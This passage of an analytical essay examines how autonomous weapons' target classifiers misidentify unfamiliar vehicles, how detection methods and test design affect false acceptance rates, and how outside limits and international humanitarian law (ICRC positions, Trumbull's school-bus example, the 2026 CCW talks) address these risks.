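Holland Michel's *Known Unknowns* argues that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant and accurate, and that match the data its developers used to build and test it. Such data are hard to obtain in conflict, because the surroundings are harsh and changeable and the enemy is trying to interfere. In a 2021 UNIDIR press release, Holland Michel says that all complex weapons fail, but that the failures of autonomous ones are distinctively "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

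A commander can be almost certain that a weapon will eventually fail without knowing which use will fail or what will cause the failure. Suppose that each use carries an independent 1% chance of meeting an object or condition that makes the weapon fail. Over 300 uses, the chance of at least one failure is 95%. This chance depends on how often the weapon is used and how varied its settings are, so "inevitable" describes a long campaign better than a single attack.

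Developers can foresee broad kinds of failure, such as errors at a steep viewing angle, but they cannot list every vehicle, modification, decoy and combination of conditions in advance. Li and colleagues' argument makes this more troubling for a weapon with a learned classifier, because the omitted cases may be the ones it classifies with high confidence.

### How far the argument reaches

An indirect measurement can still be useful. A smoke alarm, for example, measures particles in the air, which fires usually produce. Unusual features can likewise be a good sign of an unfamiliar object if the two tend to occur together. Li and colleagues show that training does not ensure this link, but they do not show that it is always absent. In the earlier radar tests, the link held well for far inputs such as photographs and noise, but much less well for near types.

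Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to Li and colleagues and calls the two sets of findings complementary. Balachandran, an independent researcher, obtained an AUROC of 32.6% for a detector on scanned documents because the test wrongly treated memos as unfamiliar, although the network had trained on them. After Balachandran retrained the network without memos, the AUROC was 91.1%. Some alarming results may therefore come from badly built tests, although Balachandran checked 24 standard pairs of image collections and did not find that their construction introduces this error.

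With the error corrected, Balachandran still found a gap like the one Li and colleagues describe. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier that had examples of the new type separated it with an AUROC of 87 to 100%, and no detector without such examples matched it. The size of the gap varied widely. For four held-out document types, Mahalanobis distance reached 86 to 94%, while the classifier reached 96 to 99%. For one topic in a collection of newsgroup posts, every detector without examples scored between 51 and 60%, while the classifier scored 88%. A developer who had tested only on the documents might have considered Mahalanobis distance quite reliable.

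The argument does not rule out detecting kinds of unfamiliar input that developers anticipate. If they expect buses and T-62s near the target area and have images of them, they can choose features that separate these from the listed types, or train the network to reject them, and then measure how often the classifier still accepts each one. Those measurements do not set an upper limit on how often it would falsely accept a vehicle that nobody thought to include, and an enemy who learns which vehicles the developers tested has a reason to use others.

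## The case for limits set by people outside the classifier

People can put an upper limit on wrong attacks without knowing how a classifier treats untested vehicles, by controlling how many of those vehicles the weapon encounters. Suppose that an area starts out empty and civilian vehicles enter it at an average rate of $r$ per hour. A weapon is active there for $t$ hours and attacks a share $q$ of the civilian vehicles it finds. On average, the number of wrong attacks is at most

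$$r \times t \times q$$

If two civilian vehicles pass every hour and the classifier attacks a share $q$ of 10% of them, the expected number of wrong attacks is 4.8 in 24 hours and 0.1 in half an hour. If nobody knows $q$, the commander can assume the worst case, 100%, which raises the half-hour figure to one. In a stretch of sea where one civilian vessel passes every 100 hours, the same assumption gives only 0.005 wrong attacks per half-hour, even if the classifier attacks everything. This worst-case calculation requires an estimate of civilian traffic but not of the classifier's errors. Surveillance can provide that estimate, though it may be badly out of date if civilians start to flee through the area.

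Armed forces already rely on limits of this kind, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many of the weapons stay in one place, and nearly all have a human operator who supervises them and can intervene. But the ICRC sees armed forces loosening these limits, for example with loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

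### The operating domain

Hodge and colleagues explain that developers derive a system's operating domain (in full, the operational design domain) from written descriptions of the system and its environment. The developers' safety claims apply only inside that domain. A car that could drive anywhere in any conditions would have the whole world as its operating domain.

The classifier learns only an approximation of this domain, so it can fail both inside and outside the limits. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the different failures with a car's traffic-sign detector. The weapon examples in the last column are invented.

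| Where the input lies | Traffic-sign example | Weapon example |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the operating domain | A Chinese sign, for a car developed for Europe | A T-72 from overhead, for a weapon that developers tested only at oblique angles |
| Inside the domain, but with too little training data | A rare sign that appears in few training images | A listed missile launcher with only a handful of training images |
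| Inside the domain, but the model did not learn it properly | A sign the model missed because developers tuned its training for the best overall score | A listed vehicle that the network still confuses with another, despite plenty of images |

Limits set by people outside the classifier can keep the weapon away from the overhead view in the top row, but they don't help with the other two rows, because there the weapon is where its developers said it could work. Only better data, better training or thorough testing can find those gaps.

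The law has a rough counterpart to the operating domain. States party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, must review the legality of every new weapon. The ICRC says reviewers must be satisfied that an autonomous weapon is lawful in its "normal or expected circumstances" of use. They must review it again after any modification that alters its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects targets. Retraining a classifier on images from a new region could therefore require a new review as well as new tests.

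Hodge and colleagues rely on out-of-distribution detection to identify when a system has left its domain. If the detector works on the classifier's features, it has the weaknesses described in earlier sections. The argument for outside limits is strongest where an instrument separate from the classifier can measure the boundary.

### What simple checks can catch

A weapon can check its position, altitude, sensor type and the time against a list of permitted values. These checks do not use the target image, so an overconfident classifier cannot affect them.

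| Breach | What could reveal it | Would the check work? |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon leaves the permitted area | Satellite or inertial navigation | Yes, unless an enemy feeds it a false position |
| The permitted period ends | A clock | Yes |
| The crew fits a sensor that developers did not test | The sensor's identification code | Yes |
| The weapon flies higher than in testing | An altimeter | Yes |
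| Fog is thicker than in testing | A visibility sensor, or simple image properties | Sometimes |
| An unlisted vehicle enters the permitted area | The classifier or its detector | Often not |
| A listed tank carries unfamiliar camouflage | The classifier or its detector | Often not |

Such checks could have prevented the failure in the Air Force test that Simpson described, because software could have recognized the new sensor before the program identified any missiles. Altitude and distance also give the viewing angle, so a weapon can be programmed not to identify objects at angles missing from its training images.

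The checks measure the weapon's own state and, at best, the weather. The operating domain also includes the types of object in the area, which an altimeter or clock cannot identify. If a T-62 drives into an area where the weapon may attack T-72s, every instrument reading stays within its limits. Only the classifier could then detect the breach, and it may have no feature that separates the two tanks.

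People can sometimes fill this gap before launch. Surveillance may show that no civilian traffic uses a road at certain hours, or that an enemy unit is alone on a plain. The weapon then depends on that earlier observation, which becomes less reliable the longer the weapon stays active.

Strict limits can also discard correct identifications. Inkawhich's classifier still identified most vehicles correctly at a steeper angle than in training, and a check that rejected that angle would have discarded those results. Somebody also has to decide what the weapon does after a limit is breached. Hodge and colleagues expect developers to decide beforehand how a system responds to each alert. A car can usually pull over and stop. For weapons that a user cannot deactivate in time, the ICRC wants an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralization, with a backup that switches the weapon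 off once it no longer serves its purpose.

### Trumbull's school buses

Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department lawyer, considers a hypothetical drone in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The drone circles over a defined area for a set period, looking for enemy armoured vehicles. When it finds one, it dives into the vehicle and explodes. In tests, it correctly identifies 99% of armoured vehicles but mistakes 10% of school buses for them.

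The danger depends heavily on the number of buses. The table assumes that there are 20 armoured vehicles, that the drones classify each vehicle once, and that there are enough drones to attack everything they identify as an armoured vehicle.

| Buses present | Armoured vehicles attacked | Buses attacked | Share of attacks that hit buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 20 | 19.8 | 2 | 9% |
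| 200 | 19.8 | 20 | 50% |
| 2,000 | 19.8 | 200 | 91% |

With 200 buses, the drones would attack about 20 armoured vehicles and 20 buses. The classifier is the same in every row, so a manufacturer could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy on armoured vehicles throughout. A buyer also needs the error rate on buses, and a commander needs to know roughly how many buses are in the area.

Loitering could increase the risk to buses. Trumbull's figure is that the drone misidentifies one in ten of the buses it detects. If testers showed the drone one image of each bus, and its errors varied randomly from image to image, ten images of the same bus would raise the chance of an attack to 65%. If the drone instead always misidentified the same tenth of buses, more images would not add to the risk. Testers can find out which is closer to the truth by showing the drone each bus repeatedly.

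Trumbull thinks the risk seems at first sight to be a serious legal and moral problem, but that commanders can greatly reduce it. They could send the drone at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus. They could also locate schools and program the drone not to fly within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of them, since he expects most school buses to be parked there overnight. In towns, they could use a smaller munition to limit harm to people near a correctly identified armoured vehicle.

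Suppose that the exclusion zones protect 190 of the 200 buses. The drones would then attack about one of the remaining ten, instead of 20 of the 200, so wrong attacks would fall by 95% with no change to the classifier. The drones would still attack almost all of the armoured vehicles if none were near the schools. The night-time restriction protects the children rather than the buses, and the smaller munition does not stop a drone from choosing a bus.

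Flying at night could itself take the drone outside its operating domain, because darkness changes the images it receives. If the figures of 99% and 10% came from daytime tests with an ordinary camera, neither would be reliable after dark. If the drone mistook half of all buses for targets at night, it would attack five of the ten exposed ones. An infrared sensor might avoid the problem, but only if developers had trained and tested the classifier on infrared images.

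The example also depends on testers having thought to show the drone school buses, because the 10% figure and all the precautions for buses follow from that test. If they did not try ambulances, tractors or water tankers, they have no such figure for those vehicles and no reason to plan around them. The precautions for buses might not suit those vehicles anyway, since ambulances drive at night and park at hospitals. Even if testers tried 29 ambulances and the drone misidentified none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the error rate for ambulances was below about 10%.

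A commander can avoid this weakness by using the drone only where there is no civilian traffic. This protects ambulances and buses, whether or not anyone tested the classifier on them. But such places are harder to find than places without school buses, especially in the towns where much modern fighting occurs.

Area and time limits would be useful even with a perfect classifier. Trumbull imagines a weapon that searches 100 square miles for enemy tanks over 24 hours. It might find a tank in an open field, where an attack would probably harm no civilians, or in a city, where an attack might kill many. Even if the classifier identifies the tank correctly, the attack may be unlawful, because the law of war also prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage.

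### Legal rules on doubt

Trumbull reads Articles 50 and 52 of Additional Protocol I as prohibiting an attack when there is doubt about whether a person or object is a lawful target. According to the ICRC, the attacker must assess whether there are sufficient indications to justify an attack, and the treaty presumes that people are civilians and that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes are civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty, but Trumbull notes that customary law requires it to distinguish military from civilian targets and to avoid excessive civilian harm.

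A school bus is normally dedicated to civilian purposes. But if the classifier labels it an armoured vehicle with 97% confidence, nothing at the moment of attack indicates that the presumption should apply. If the rule covered only doubt that arose inside the weapon, a weapon with an overconfident classifier could attack school buses without violating it.

The ICRC avoids this result by placing the legal assessment earlier. It argues that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, because no person makes a decision after that. On this view, commanders must be satisfied before activation that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, wherever and whenever the weapon operates. The commander in Trumbull's example knows about the 10% error rate and so has reason for doubt before launch, however high the drone's confidence later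 is. The ICRC acknowledges that states and lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If it began only when the weapon selected a target, there might be no person involved at that point who could have doubts.

Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, considering military and humanitarian factors. Attackers can meet this duty without a warning from the classifier, for example by checking with another sensor or drone. The ICRC adds that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If a weapon under direct human control would allow someone to look at the target first, the commander may have to use that weapon instead.

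The same article requires attackers to call off or pause an attack once it is clear that the target is not military. After activation, an operator can learn this only by watching or from a signal sent by the weapon. If the drone has lost its radio link and its classifier labels the bus an armoured vehicle with high confidence, nobody receives any reason to cancel. This duty depends more than any other in the treaty on the weapon's ability to detect uncertainty in its own classifications. The ICRC would reduce that dependence by requiring designs that let a person monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time.

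US policy puts a similar duty on weapon design. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trumbull cited that requirement as current policy in November 2025. The directive's January 2023 version also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended, or else to end the engagement or seek further input from the operator.

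A weapon can meet the requirement for time and area by using a clock and a navigation system. But if the commander intends a drone to attack only armoured vehicles and it attacks a bus that it has mistaken for one, its software registers no breach, so the drone does not stop or ask for input. For errors of identification, the requirement works only if the classifier or a detector registers that something is wrong. A request for input also helps only if the operator can judge the object better than the weapon can.

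### Whether unpredictability should be unlawful

Trumbull argues that uncertainty about what a weapon will hit does not by itself make its use unlawful. Circumstances can also change between the launch and impact of a long-range conventional missile, and combatants always act on incomplete and sometimes false information. The law requires them to make reasonable assessments in good faith, using the information they have or should have, and does not hold them responsible for every mistake that harms civilians. Whether a particular use is lawful depends on what the weapon can do and how and where the operator uses it.

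The comparison with a missile is only partly convincing. Somebody who fires a missile at an ammunition depot has chosen that depot, and the main risk is that the scene will change before impact, since a civilian lorry may arrive. Somebody who launches Trumbull's drone has chosen only a category of target, and the classifier determines what falls into it. The drone's commander therefore also has to consider the risk that the classifier will misidentify an object.

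The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It compares using them to firing blind. The prohibition would cover weapons that are unpredictable by design, and the use of any other autonomous weapon when its user cannot anticipate the effects. The ICRC is especially concerned about opaque systems and about machine learning that continues during an attack. The target classifiers discussed so far do not change after training, so of these two concerns only opacity applies to them.

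The ICRC and Trumbull partly agree about the school buses. The ICRC says that activating a weapon against a certain type of military vehicle would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. That clearly covers a daytime launch among 200 buses, a risk that Trumbull also finds unacceptable at first sight. Trumbull thinks the commander can be confident of not striking civilian objects if the drone flies at night and the exclusion zones are in place. The ICRC would still have to consider the ten remaining buses, and its proposed treaty would allow the drone only where there were no civilians or civilian objects.

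According to the ICRC, activating a weapon is an indiscriminate attack if the user does not know whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger it, and if so, what. Testers can partly answer that question for a simple fuse that reacts to weight. For a learned classifier, they can list only some of the objects that would trigger it, because they cannot test every vehicle in every condition. Taken literally, the ICRC's standard would rule out using such classifiers anywhere an untested object might appear.

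Trumbull's standard treats missing tests more leniently. If the drone strikes an ambulance and nobody had tested ambulances, the commander may have made a reasonable assessment with the information available. The words "should have" give armed forces some reason to test widely, but a developer who tests fewer objects also gives commanders fewer known reasons for doubt. Under the ICRC's standard, not knowing is itself a reason not to activate the weapon. The ICRC's approach to missing tests fits the evidence about overconfidence better, because a classifier's confidence is weak evidence about objects missing from its training and testing.

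The ICRC's proposal is less clear about how much knowledge is enough. The testers in Trumbull's example can predict that the drone will attack about one bus in ten, but not which one. The ICRC considers a similar problem with swarms, whose behaviour people can predict only as a range of probabilities, and finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could anticipate their effects. If the same reasoning applied to a single classifier, even a precisely measured error rate would not make the classifier predictable. Yet the ICRC asks only that a user be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate, and gives no acceptable error rate.

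The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. This would exclude a civilian bus that soldiers have borrowed for a day, which might be back in civilian use by the time the weapon struck. The restriction addresses changes in an object's legal status but is less effective against misidentification, although the ICRC argues that such targets are usually easier to distinguish from civilian objects. It says that a submarine's signature is unlikely to be confused with a merchant ship's, whereas a weapon targeting army utility trucks could easily strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Trumbull's drone attacks only armoured vehicles, which are military by nature, but still mistakes a tenth of school buses for them.

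States have limited mines for longer than any other weapon that cannot assess its own targets. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, since a person or vehicle sets them off without any further human decision. In 1907 states agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. In 1996 they adopted rules on landmines that included fences, monitoring and limits on how long a mine could remain active. Most states soon judged such measures insufficient for mines that target people and agreed in 1997 to ban those mines. The 1997 treaty does not ban mines that target vehicles.

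This history supports the view that law can regulate a weapon without expecting it to recognize an error. It also shows that legal limits may not protect civilians well enough in practice. A modern drone can enforce some limits itself, by switching off when its time runs out, whereas a fence around a minefield needs people to maintain it. The ICRC draws on the landmine ban to argue for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people.

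### The United Nations text and the November 2026 conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that regulates particular types of weapon. They decide by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted elements for a possible agreement. The group's *Rolling Text* (2025), in its 18 December version, would have prohibited the use of lethal autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires.

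The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) explains that the draft of July 2026 kept that prohibition. The draft also called for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for adequate predictability and reliability in how the weapons identify, select and engage targets. These duties fall on the people who develop, test and use the weapons, so a confident classifier cannot satisfy them by itself. Testing in varied conditions would also uncover more errors like the one with school buses. Unlike earlier versions, however, the draft did not restrict the weapons to targets that are military by nature. The ICRC asked states to restore this restriction and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations.

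On 25 August, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric called for a binding agreement to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, as JURIST reported in *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave a summary at a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He said that the agreed measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The July wording may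 therefore differ in detail from the adopted text.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) likewise found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, however, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the elements did not create new legal obligations or expand existing ones.

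The CCW's review conference in Geneva had to decide in November whether to turn this text into a treaty. At the start of the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account of the talks. Early on Saturday 21 November, states were still considering a weaker text that would have had them "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and dropped the reference to prohibitions and restrictions.

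CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weakened agreement to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and noted that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

A future instrument could still prohibit unpredictable weapons, but the new mandate does not require it to, and any state can block such a provision. Until then, existing law applies, and governments interpret it differently. In the September transcript, Russia agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law of war, but said each state should decide for itself what form that control takes.

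## How often unfamiliar objects pass as familiar ones

The first three views disagree most about the false acceptance rate for new object types that resemble listed ones. People who build detectors expect this rate to fall as networks and familiarity scores improve, while Li and colleagues expect it to stay high. Advocates of abstention also need it to be low, because every identification of an unlisted object is wrong. Recent measurements settle part of the dispute, but most use ordinary photographs rather than military imagery.

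### A test built from labelling errors

In September 2026 a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague described *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a collection of 655 photographs showing 522 types of object missing from ImageNet's list of 1,000. All of them come from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images that researchers normally use to measure accuracy on the listed types. An earlier relabelling project could not match 2,597 of these images to any listed type. Two annotators separately examined each of the 2,597, using a reverse image search, a description by the AI model GPT-5.4 and a selection of listed types that people or models easily confuse with the object shown. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed. They kept a photograph only if they could name the object and its name was not on the list. Of the rest, 962 showed a listed type and 980 were too ambiguous to use.

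The photographs are therefore selected for difficulty. Human checkers working on ImageNet had accepted each one as an example of a listed type. They accepted a tayra as a weasel, for instance, and a diesel locomotive as an electric one. The familiar images come from the same source, so differences in style or resolution also give a detector little help. The results don't estimate how often a randomly chosen unlisted object would pass as familiar. They are more relevant to lookalikes, such as a T-62 tank that a trained person might mistake for a T-72.

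The Prague group tested 21 detectors on eight supervised models (networks trained or fine-tuned with ImageNet's labels). The table gives false acceptance rates for four of these models. The middle column uses the detector that performed best for each model, and the last column averages the best results on 14 other collections.

| Model | Stated confidence, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* | Best of 21 detectors, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* | Best detectors, 14 other collections |
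|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (26 million weights) | 85.8% | 80.2% | 57.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B (89 million) | 78.0% | 69.2% | 29.7% |
| EVA02-L (305 million) | 70.5% | 65.0% | 21.2% |
| DINOv3-7B (6.7 billion) | 80.2% | 64.4% | 27.8% |

The best supervised pairing, DINOv3-7B with a variant of Mahalanobis distance, still accepted 64.4% of the unlisted objects. The variant subtracts how far the image is from the overall average of familiar images, which cancels much of the variation that all the types share. The group tried 22 more supervised models, and none did better.

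These figures give some support to both sides. Replacing ResNet50 with EVA02-L cut the average rate on the other collections by almost two thirds, so better networks do help, but it cut the rate on the difficult photographs by only a fifth. A simple abstention rule based on stated confidence did worst, and would have let through at least 70% of the objects with every model tested. Even the middle column somewhat overstates performance, because the group picked the best of 21 detectors after seeing the results, while a developer has to pick one beforehand.

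Much of this weakness would not have shown up in AUROC. On IN1k-OOD, the hardest of the other collections, EVA02-L's best AUROC was 83.3% and its best false acceptance rate was 48.2%. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, the AUROC was slightly better, at 84.2%, but the false acceptance rate was almost 17 percentage points worse.

### Supplying the names of unlisted objects

The study's summary puts the lowest false acceptance rate for any method at 51%. That result came from SigLIP2-g, a vision-language model, which learned from images paired with text and can compare a picture with any phrase. The detector, called NegLabel, gives the model a second vocabulary made up of objects that are not on the list. It then calculates what share of the image's similarity falls on the listed names:

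$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{h(x)\cdot t_c/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{h(x)\cdot t_c/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{h(x)\cdot \hat{t}_m/\tau}}$$

Here $h(x)$ contains the image's features, $t_c$ those of a listed name, and $\hat{t}_m$ those of an unlisted one. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, so small differences in similarity have a large effect.

Suppose a photograph of a T-62 has a similarity of 0.30 to "T-72", 0.25 to "BMP-2" and 0.24 to "BTR-70". If the only unlisted name is "bus", with a similarity of 0.20, the score is over 99.99% and the tank passes as familiar. If the developers add "T-62" to the unlisted names and its similarity is 0.31, the score for the same image and model drops to 27%.

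The Prague group compared several sources of unlisted names, with these results for SigLIP2-g:

| Unlisted names | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven ordinary scores) | 71.8% |
| 5,000 dictionary words chosen for being unlike the listed names | 68.9% |
| About 19,600 names that GPT-5.4 proposed as easy to confuse with listed types | 51.3% |
| Both of these vocabularies | 51.2% |
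| The correct names of the 522 unlisted types | 6.0% |

The last row shows that the model had already computed features that separate most of the unfamiliar objects from the listed types. Any irreducible error, in Li and colleagues' sense, must therefore be small for this model. The remaining false acceptances came mostly from gaps in the vocabulary. The method in the last row can't be used as a detector, because it requires knowing in advance what the unfamiliar objects are.

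This is fairly encouraging for military use, since an armed force can make a much better list of the world's armoured vehicles than GPT-5.4 can make of everything that resembles 1,000 everyday objects. The list would not include improvised or heavily modified vehicles. The model must also connect each name with what the vehicle looks like to the weapon's sensor, and it is doubtful that it can do this for radar. Shaya's early tests on MSTAR used features from CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, and from SARCLIP, a version for radar images. Without further training, these features performed much worse than fine-tuned networks.

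### Near and far types

Detectors can be nearly perfect when the unfamiliar objects are very different from the listed ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, used car models as the listed types and photographs of plants, scenes and textures as the unfamiliar inputs. All seven methods they compared had an average false acceptance rate below 0.5%, but the test included no unlisted cars. When Zhang and colleagues held back some types of car in the experiments described earlier, every method accepted at least 31% of them.

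*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for one method on both kinds of input. It also uses a vision-language model with a vocabulary of unlisted names.

| Listed types | Near test | False acceptance | Far test | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ImageNet types | Photographs of similar unlisted types | 60.9% | Textures | 18.2% |
| 100 types in small photographs | Ten other types | 60.1% | Handwritten digits | 0.01% |
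| Ten types in small photographs | 100 other types | 37.3% | Handwritten digits | 0% |

The near test in the top row is NINCO, where EVA02-L with its best detector accepted only 16.9% of the unfamiliar images as familiar. A stronger model can therefore make a large difference on near types of moderate difficulty. *DUO* (2026), a method published in November that scores images with a diffusion model, also improved results on near types. Its AUROC on near tests with small photographs averaged 83.5%, compared with 79.4% for an earlier method. The 83.5% average is about the same as the AFRL result for held-out military vehicles.

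The average acceptance rate for near and far objects depends mainly on how many of each the testers included. Suppose a detector accepts 1% of far objects and 60% of near ones as familiar. In a test with 900 far objects and 100 near ones, it accepts 69, or 6.9%. With 100 far objects and 900 near ones, it accepts 541, or 54.1%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 6.9% rate to a buyer whose weapon will encounter the second mix of objects.

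Weapons are likely to be closer to the second case. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the three stages of a classical automatic radar recognition system. The first discards parts of the scene that obviously contain no target, the second removes false alarms caused by clutter, and the third classifies whatever remains by type. If the early stages work, trees and rocks seldom reach the classifier, and most of the unfamiliar objects that do will resemble targets. An opponent may also choose the inputs, and then the error rate on a fixed collection of images is a poor guide to how the weapon will perform in use.

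Even a collection labeled "near" can be an easy test when the listed types come from one kind of sensor. *Domain Feature Collapse* points out that the standard near and far collections are both easy for a classifier trained only on X-rays, for example, because neither contains X-rays. The safety-critical test is to train on about two thirds of the types in a collection and use the rest as unknowns. For a radar classifier, the unknowns would be other vehicles seen by the same radar.

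### Rankings that change with the data

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested whether a developer should choose the detector with the best published results. They ran seven detectors with CLIP on 17 collections of familiar images, without training any detector on unfamiliar images. The table gives false acceptance rates for five of them. The last column covers 16 collections because one overlapped with the test images.

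| Detector | ImageNet | Bird species | Satellite images | 100 types in small photographs | Worst of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 68% | 77% | 98% | 87% | 98% |
| Highest type score | 75% | 2% | 61% | 65% | 100% |
| Energy score | 97% | 21% | 22% | 78% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96% | 2% | 0% | 39% | 96% |
| NegLabel | 47% | 2% | 38% | 89% | 89% |

Someone who tested only on ImageNet would have chosen NegLabel and rejected Mahalanobis distance. But on satellite images, Mahalanobis distance accepted 0% of the unfamiliar inputs, to the nearest percent, while NegLabel accepted 38%. Each of the seven detectors accepted more than 80% on at least one collection. When De la Jara and colleagues compared CLIP with two other vision-language models, the best of five detectors also depended on the model in seven of 13 groups of data.

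The reversals arise because stated confidence depends only on the differences between type scores, while the energy score also keeps their overall level. On ImageNet, a familiar photograph usually matches one of the 1,000 names much better than the rest, so the differences are informative. CLIP was trained mainly on ordinary captioned photographs, and a satellite image matches none of its listed names especially well, so the differences contain little information but the overall level is still useful. NegLabel has a separate weakness. It takes its unlisted names from a general English dictionary, and the method selected almost the same words for every collection, whether or not they suited the images.

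De la Jara and colleagues therefore propose combining the original detector's score with a measure of overall level and a measure of differences. Their rule converts each score into a percentile among familiar images and uses the lowest, so one unusual score is enough to flag an image. With a detector closely related to stated confidence, this reduced the average false acceptance rate on five tasks from 42.6% to 30.5%. But when they applied the rule to two other models, five of the ten results got worse.

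The study is limited as evidence about weapons. Most of its collections use the same pool of ordinary photographs as unfamiliar inputs, and some of these may show listed types, so De la Jara and colleagues call those results stress tests. They also studied only detectors that need no training for the task. A detector built for one radar and one target list might be more dependable, but its developers would have to show this with images from that radar, because a ranking on photographs is weak evidence.

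### What a radar classifier learns from the ground

Shaya's experiments, published in November 2026, concern vehicles on the classifier's list, but they are relevant to detecting unlisted ones because they show what the network's features measure. Shaya trained and tested networks on whole radar images, on images with the vehicle blanked out, and on images with everything except the vehicle blanked out.

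| Test images | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Only the vehicle | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, standard test | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, scenes used in training | 96.8% | 75.6% | 94.7% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

Shaya left only a 16-pixel-wide frame of ground around the edge of each MSTAR image, and the network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time. MSTAR's ten military vehicles each seem to appear in recognizable surroundings, a flaw that radar researchers have known about since at least 2004.

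ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes, has the same problem. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8% when Shaya trained networks on the two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on the factory, city and woodland scenes.

SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the ground even more than the network pretrained on photographs. With the vehicle blanked out, it scored 79.2% on MSTAR, about six points higher than that network. On new scenes, it correctly identified only 16.8% of whole images. This gives less reason to expect that pretraining will supply the features a detector needs, since some of the features it adds may describe terrain.

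Shaya did not run a detector, so the effects on detection have to be inferred. If the features partly describe the ground, a detector that scores familiarity from them could accept an unlisted vehicle parked on familiar soil and flag a listed tank on new soil. Tests on MSTAR, including the AFRL test with held-out vehicles, may also overstate how well detectors work, because each new vehicle type could come with its own recognizable background. A fair test would need listed and unlisted vehicles on the same ground.

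### Missing angles and when to refer

Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not reduce the loss of accuracy that Shaya found at untrained angles. At a gap of 15°, networks trained at one angle averaged 57.9% accuracy and those trained at three averaged 56.3%. Adding a distant angle could also lower accuracy. In tests at 45°, accuracy was 71.0% after training at 30° alone, but 63.9% when the same number of images was divided between 15° and 30°. More angles might help if there were many more images of each, but Shaya did not test this.

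Developers often have images at a given angle for most vehicles but not all. Shaya also tested gaps smaller than 45° in the experiment where ten of the 40 vehicle types lacked images at the test angle. The second column below gives accuracy when all 40 types lack those images, and the last two columns cover only the ten types that lacked them in this experiment.

| Gap | All 40 types lack the angle | Ten types lack it | Images of the ten assigned to the other 30 |
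|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 30° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 45° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

The network does worse on a vehicle type with no training images at the test angle when other types have them. At the largest gap, it labeled 89.5% of the images of such vehicles as one of the 30 well-covered types, compared with 75% if it had guessed at random. Shaya's explanation is that only those 30 types appeared at the steep angle during training, so the network uses the look of that angle as a clue that the vehicle is probably one of them.

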